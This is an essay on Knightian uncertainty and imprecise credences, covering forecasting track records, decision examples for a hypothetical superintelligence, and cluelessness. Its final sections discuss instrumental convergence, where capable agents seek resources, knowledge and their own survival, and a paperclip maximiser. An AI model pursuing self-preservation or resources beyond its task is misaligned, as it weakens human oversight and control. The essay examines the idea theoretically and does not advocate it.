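Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* proposes a way to quantify unawareness. Some people report the credences their model of the world implies, while others first adjust for flaws or gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still report a credence of 10 to 30 per cent that they will. Ngo thinks the adjustment is reasonable because people often don't know which questions to ask. If someone had asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023, nobody could have answered that it would be computer science, which did not yet exist.

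Ngo suggests that we can estimate what a model leaves out, even though this may seem contradictory. The estimate relies on the evidence behind the model, such as how long its owner has thought about the topic and how many of her predictions have succeeded. The stronger this evidence, the smaller the adjustment for what the model omits should be. On this account, Knightian uncertainty shrinks as an agent builds up a record.

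Ngo suggests reporting three figures, for example 60 per cent true, 10 per cent false and 30 per cent Knightian uncertainty. If the agent has no opinion about what happens in the Knightian part, this amounts to a credence ranging from 0.6 to 0.9. Ngo observes that people often add the Knightian part to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof, and calls this unprincipled. In the example, two people with the same beliefs would report 0.6 and 0.9 if they placed the burden of proof on different sides.

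Evidence can make the size of the Knightian part precise without reducing it. Suppose 10 of 40 earlier models failed for reasons that nobody had considered. With Walley's method and priors worth two observations, the chance that the next model will fail in this way is between 0.238 and 0.286. After 1,000 failures in 4,000 models, it is between 0.2499 and 0.2504. The agent then knows almost exactly how often such models fail, but any credence that relies on one of them is still an interval about 0.25 wide.

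She could narrow it by studying what happened in the 1,000 failures. If the event occurred in 400 of them, she might give it a credence of 0.4 in the next failure. One of the replies to Ngo makes the related point that doubt about a pessimistic model is reassuring only if whatever the agent falls back on when the model fails is more optimistic. But past failures are a guide only if the next one will resemble them, and people appeal to Knightian uncertainty mostly about events for which they doubt this.

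Another reply is to name the main ways a model could break and what each would look like. That turns some of the unknown into ordinary uncertainty, and a superintelligence could presumably do it better than anyone. The answer in the same discussion is that the most important cases are harder to name, because the doubt is whether the model's concepts will turn out to mean anything. A chemist who was unsure how much phlogiston weighed could have listed many sources of error in her scales without suspecting that phlogiston didn't exist.

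### Can machines remove Knightian uncertainty?

Management theorists have asked the same question about business, because many of them hold that entrepreneurs profit by acting where nobody can calculate the odds. Townsend, Hunt and Rady, in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, credit Knight's book with exploring both the nature of uncertainty and the limits of what people can know. An AI that reasons better than people can overcome limits on what they know, but may be unable to overcome uncertainty that comes from the world.

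Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, divide Knightian uncertainty into four related problems, and a company planning a drone delivery service could face all of them. It doesn't know which towns would use the service (actor ignorance). Its success may depend on events that nothing yet determines (practical indeterminism). Someone may invent a product that makes drones pointless (agentic novelty). And the company and its rivals will each respond to what they expect the other to do (competitive recursion).

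Data and thought affect these problems differently. A survey would reduce the company's ignorance of the towns. Indeterminism doesn't require imprecision, since a credence of exactly 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads is precise even if nothing yet determines how it will land. Novelty is a form of unawareness, because the company can't give a probability to a product nobody has imagined. The rivals' responses mean that a forecast can change what it predicts, and more data may not solve that problem.

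Townsend and colleagues conclude that in some areas these problems are computationally irreducible, which limits the use of AI. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it will turn out is to run it step by step. If a market were like this, even a superintelligence could not calculate the market's state ten years from now much sooner than the market reached it. The superintelligence might still have precise credences about that state if many similar markets had already run their course.

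Weiser and von Krogh are more hopeful in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*. They think AI can relax the limits of human decision making by scanning the environment, combining ideas into new alternatives and modelling scenarios. *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a commentary by Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) on *Are the Futures Computable?*, goes further in its title, which calls for revising the concept itself. These positions are less opposed than they look, because a machine that finds more alternatives and models more scenarios will have fewer gaps than a person, but none of the tools that Weiser and von Krogh list fixes a single probability for each scenario.

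### What a good forecasting record shows

The strongest practical evidence for precision would be a record of success in forecasting one-off events. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tests whether large language models can forecast better than people. It suggests that they might, because they have access to far more information than managers do and don't tire or lose attention. The test is a fully prospective tournament about new business ventures. All forecasts come before the outcomes, so a model can't be remembering an answer it has read.

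A forecaster can rank ventures correctly without precise credences. If the forecaster's credence in success ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 for one venture and from 0.2 to 0.4 for another, every member of the credal set ranks the first venture higher. An investor who can fund just one of them can choose using this ranking alone.

Scores can measure precision more directly, but only with many questions. Suppose the true chance of each event is 0.25. One forecaster always gives the true chance, and another always overstates it by d. The accurate forecaster's squared error is lower by d² per question on average. Her lead reaches twice its standard deviation after about 3/d² independent questions.

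| Gap between the forecasters | Questions needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 7,500 |
| 0.001 | 3,000,000 |

A few hundred good forecasts therefore support a claim to be precise to about 0.1, but not to 0.01. An agent whose credences were ranges 0.02 wide could choose any value in each range and score almost as well as if she had known the exact chance, so her score would not show that the evidence favoured the value she chose.

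DiGiovanni accepts that people can forecast with some precision in some domains, but thinks it unclear how far this extends to the development of a superintelligence, where feedback on the questions that matter is rare. He thinks credences should become gradually less precise the more unprecedented the event. If so, opponents who cite forecasters' success with increasingly novel questions are disagreeing with him about how quickly precision should fall. More resolved questions would help settle that disagreement for events in the next few years, but not for outcomes centuries away.

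### Three decisions

To make its choices, a superintelligence would need only a credal set whose members all favoured the same option, not precise credences about everything. Suppose it runs a power grid. Starting a reserve generator costs 3, and a shortage without the generator costs 100, so starting it is worthwhile if the probability of a shortage is above 0.03. In 10,000 similar days, there were 500 shortages. With priors worth two observations, its credence in a shortage tomorrow ranges from 0.0500 to 0.0502. With priors worth a thousand, the range is 0.045 to 0.136, and every member still favours starting the generator. For recurring predictions like this one, vast data does nearly everything expected on the optimistic view, as long as the days remain similar.

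Suppose a superintelligence has to guard one of two computer systems against a rival. If unguarded, the main system suffers damage of 10 from an attack and the backup suffers 5. Guarding the main system is better if the probability that the rival attacks it is above 1/3. The rival chose the main system in 600 of 1,000 past attacks, so the credal set is effectively sharp. But those attacks are evidence about how the rival behaved before the defence changed. If the rival notices that the superintelligence now always guards the main system, it will attack the backup every time.

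The defender does not need a precise credence about which system the rival will attack. If it guards the main system at random two thirds of the time, the expected damage is about 3.33 either way, so it would know how much damage to expect even if its credence ranged from 0 to 1.

The distant consequences of an act are much harder to predict. Suppose building a clinic would save 100 lives and also slightly change the probability that humanity has a long future, worth 10 billion lives. The change could come through population, politics or events nobody has thought of. If it ranges from a decrease of one in a million to an increase of one in a million, the expected result ranges from 9,900 lives lost to 10,100 saved. Philosophers call an agent clueless when she can't say which of two acts has the better consequences overall.

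The agent would be effectively sharp only if it could rule out a fall in the probability of more than one in 100 million. Using track records to tell apart two forecasters who differ by that much would take about 3 × 10^16 resolved questions, and there is only one far future. Physicists know some very small probabilities, but they derive them from theories tested in other ways. A superintelligence would need a comparably good theory of history. Perhaps it could find one, but more data about the past would not be enough by itself.

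Many people reply that the unknown effects cancel out, since we have no idea which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is no reason to think the two sides exactly equal, and that they will stop seeming equal as soon as we discover a new effect. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent who conditions can judge the two sides equal now while expecting every discovery to favor one of them. The first is stronger, because the clinic's 100 lives decide the matter only if the balance is accurate to within one in 100 million, and ignorance alone can't justify that much precision.

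Other decision rules can give an answer without narrowing the range. Minimax regret favours building the clinic, because building could turn out at most 9,900 lives worse than not building, while not building could turn out up to 10,100 lives worse than building. But the rule would favour not building if the possible fall in the probability were 3 per cent larger, and the evidence does not fix the limits of the range that accurately.

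A milder proposal is to weigh each act by the share of the credal set that favours it. A reader of *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* doubts that a credal set contains any useful information beyond what all its members agree on. The share depends on how we measure the set. Suppose an act is worth doing if an event has a probability above 0.5, and the credence in the event ranges from 0.4 to 0.9. Then 80 per cent of the range favours the act if we measure it by probability, but 96 per cent does if we measure it by odds. Choosing between these measures is as arbitrary as choosing how to divide up the colours of marbles.

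### Would a clueless agent still seek knowledge?

Many researchers expect instrumental convergence, in which capable agents with very different goals seek some of the same things, such as knowledge, resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that an impartial altruist can't justify preferring any act to any other. If an agent could in principle stop being clueless about some class of strategies, it seems strange that steps towards doing so would be no better justified than random acts.

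An agent can be clueless about which of two acts is better without being clueless about whether to find out more. Suppose act A gains 1 if a certain theory is true and loses 1 if it is false, while act B does the reverse. The agent's credence in the theory ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, so A has the higher expected payoff on some credences in its credal set and B on others. On none of them does either act have an expected gain above 0.4. An experiment that revealed whether the theory is true would let the agent choose the right act and gain 1. Running the experiment is therefore better on every credence in the set, even if it reduces the final payoff by 0.5.

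The argument fails if the experiment has long-run consequences of its own. DiGiovanni gives the example of an altruist who spends free time thinking about whether an intervention is robust. This may change which strategies she thinks of later and lead her to attempt something worse than she otherwise would have. If the experiment in the simple case could also change the long-run future by anything from −10 to +10, the members of the set would no longer agree that it was worth doing.

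*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* accepts that learning can go wrong, and that free information can even harm agents with imprecise credences. But it doubts that such cases undermine learning in general. Our future selves may differ from us a little without making inquiry a gamble. Learning also seems to work similarly in many fields, so it is unclear why it should fail only for people who care about everyone impartially. This is a good reason to trust learning where people have seen its results, but a weaker one where the benefit lies in the far future, since nobody has seen whether people who learned more about the far future made it better.

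The same post asks whether an ambitious paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would be clueless too. If it cared about all the paperclips that would ever exist, its acts would have the same unknown distant effects as an altruist's. If it only wanted as many as possible by next Friday, most of those effects wouldn't matter, and knowledge and steel would be useful under nearly every probability function in its set. Instrumental convergence is therefore easiest to defend for agents with near-term goals.

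Cluelessness would not necessarily make a machine passive either. A common rule for imprecise credences, called maximality, permits any act unless some alternative is better under every member of the credal set. The rule permits a clueless agent to seek resources or to do nothing, so the rule alone doesn't determine which it will do. That would depend on whatever settles such cases in practice, such as habits from training or a precise prior that its designers chose for convenience. A machine with an arbitrary precise prior would pursue knowledge and resources whenever that prior favoured doing so, even though its evidence might be no better than the clueless agent's.
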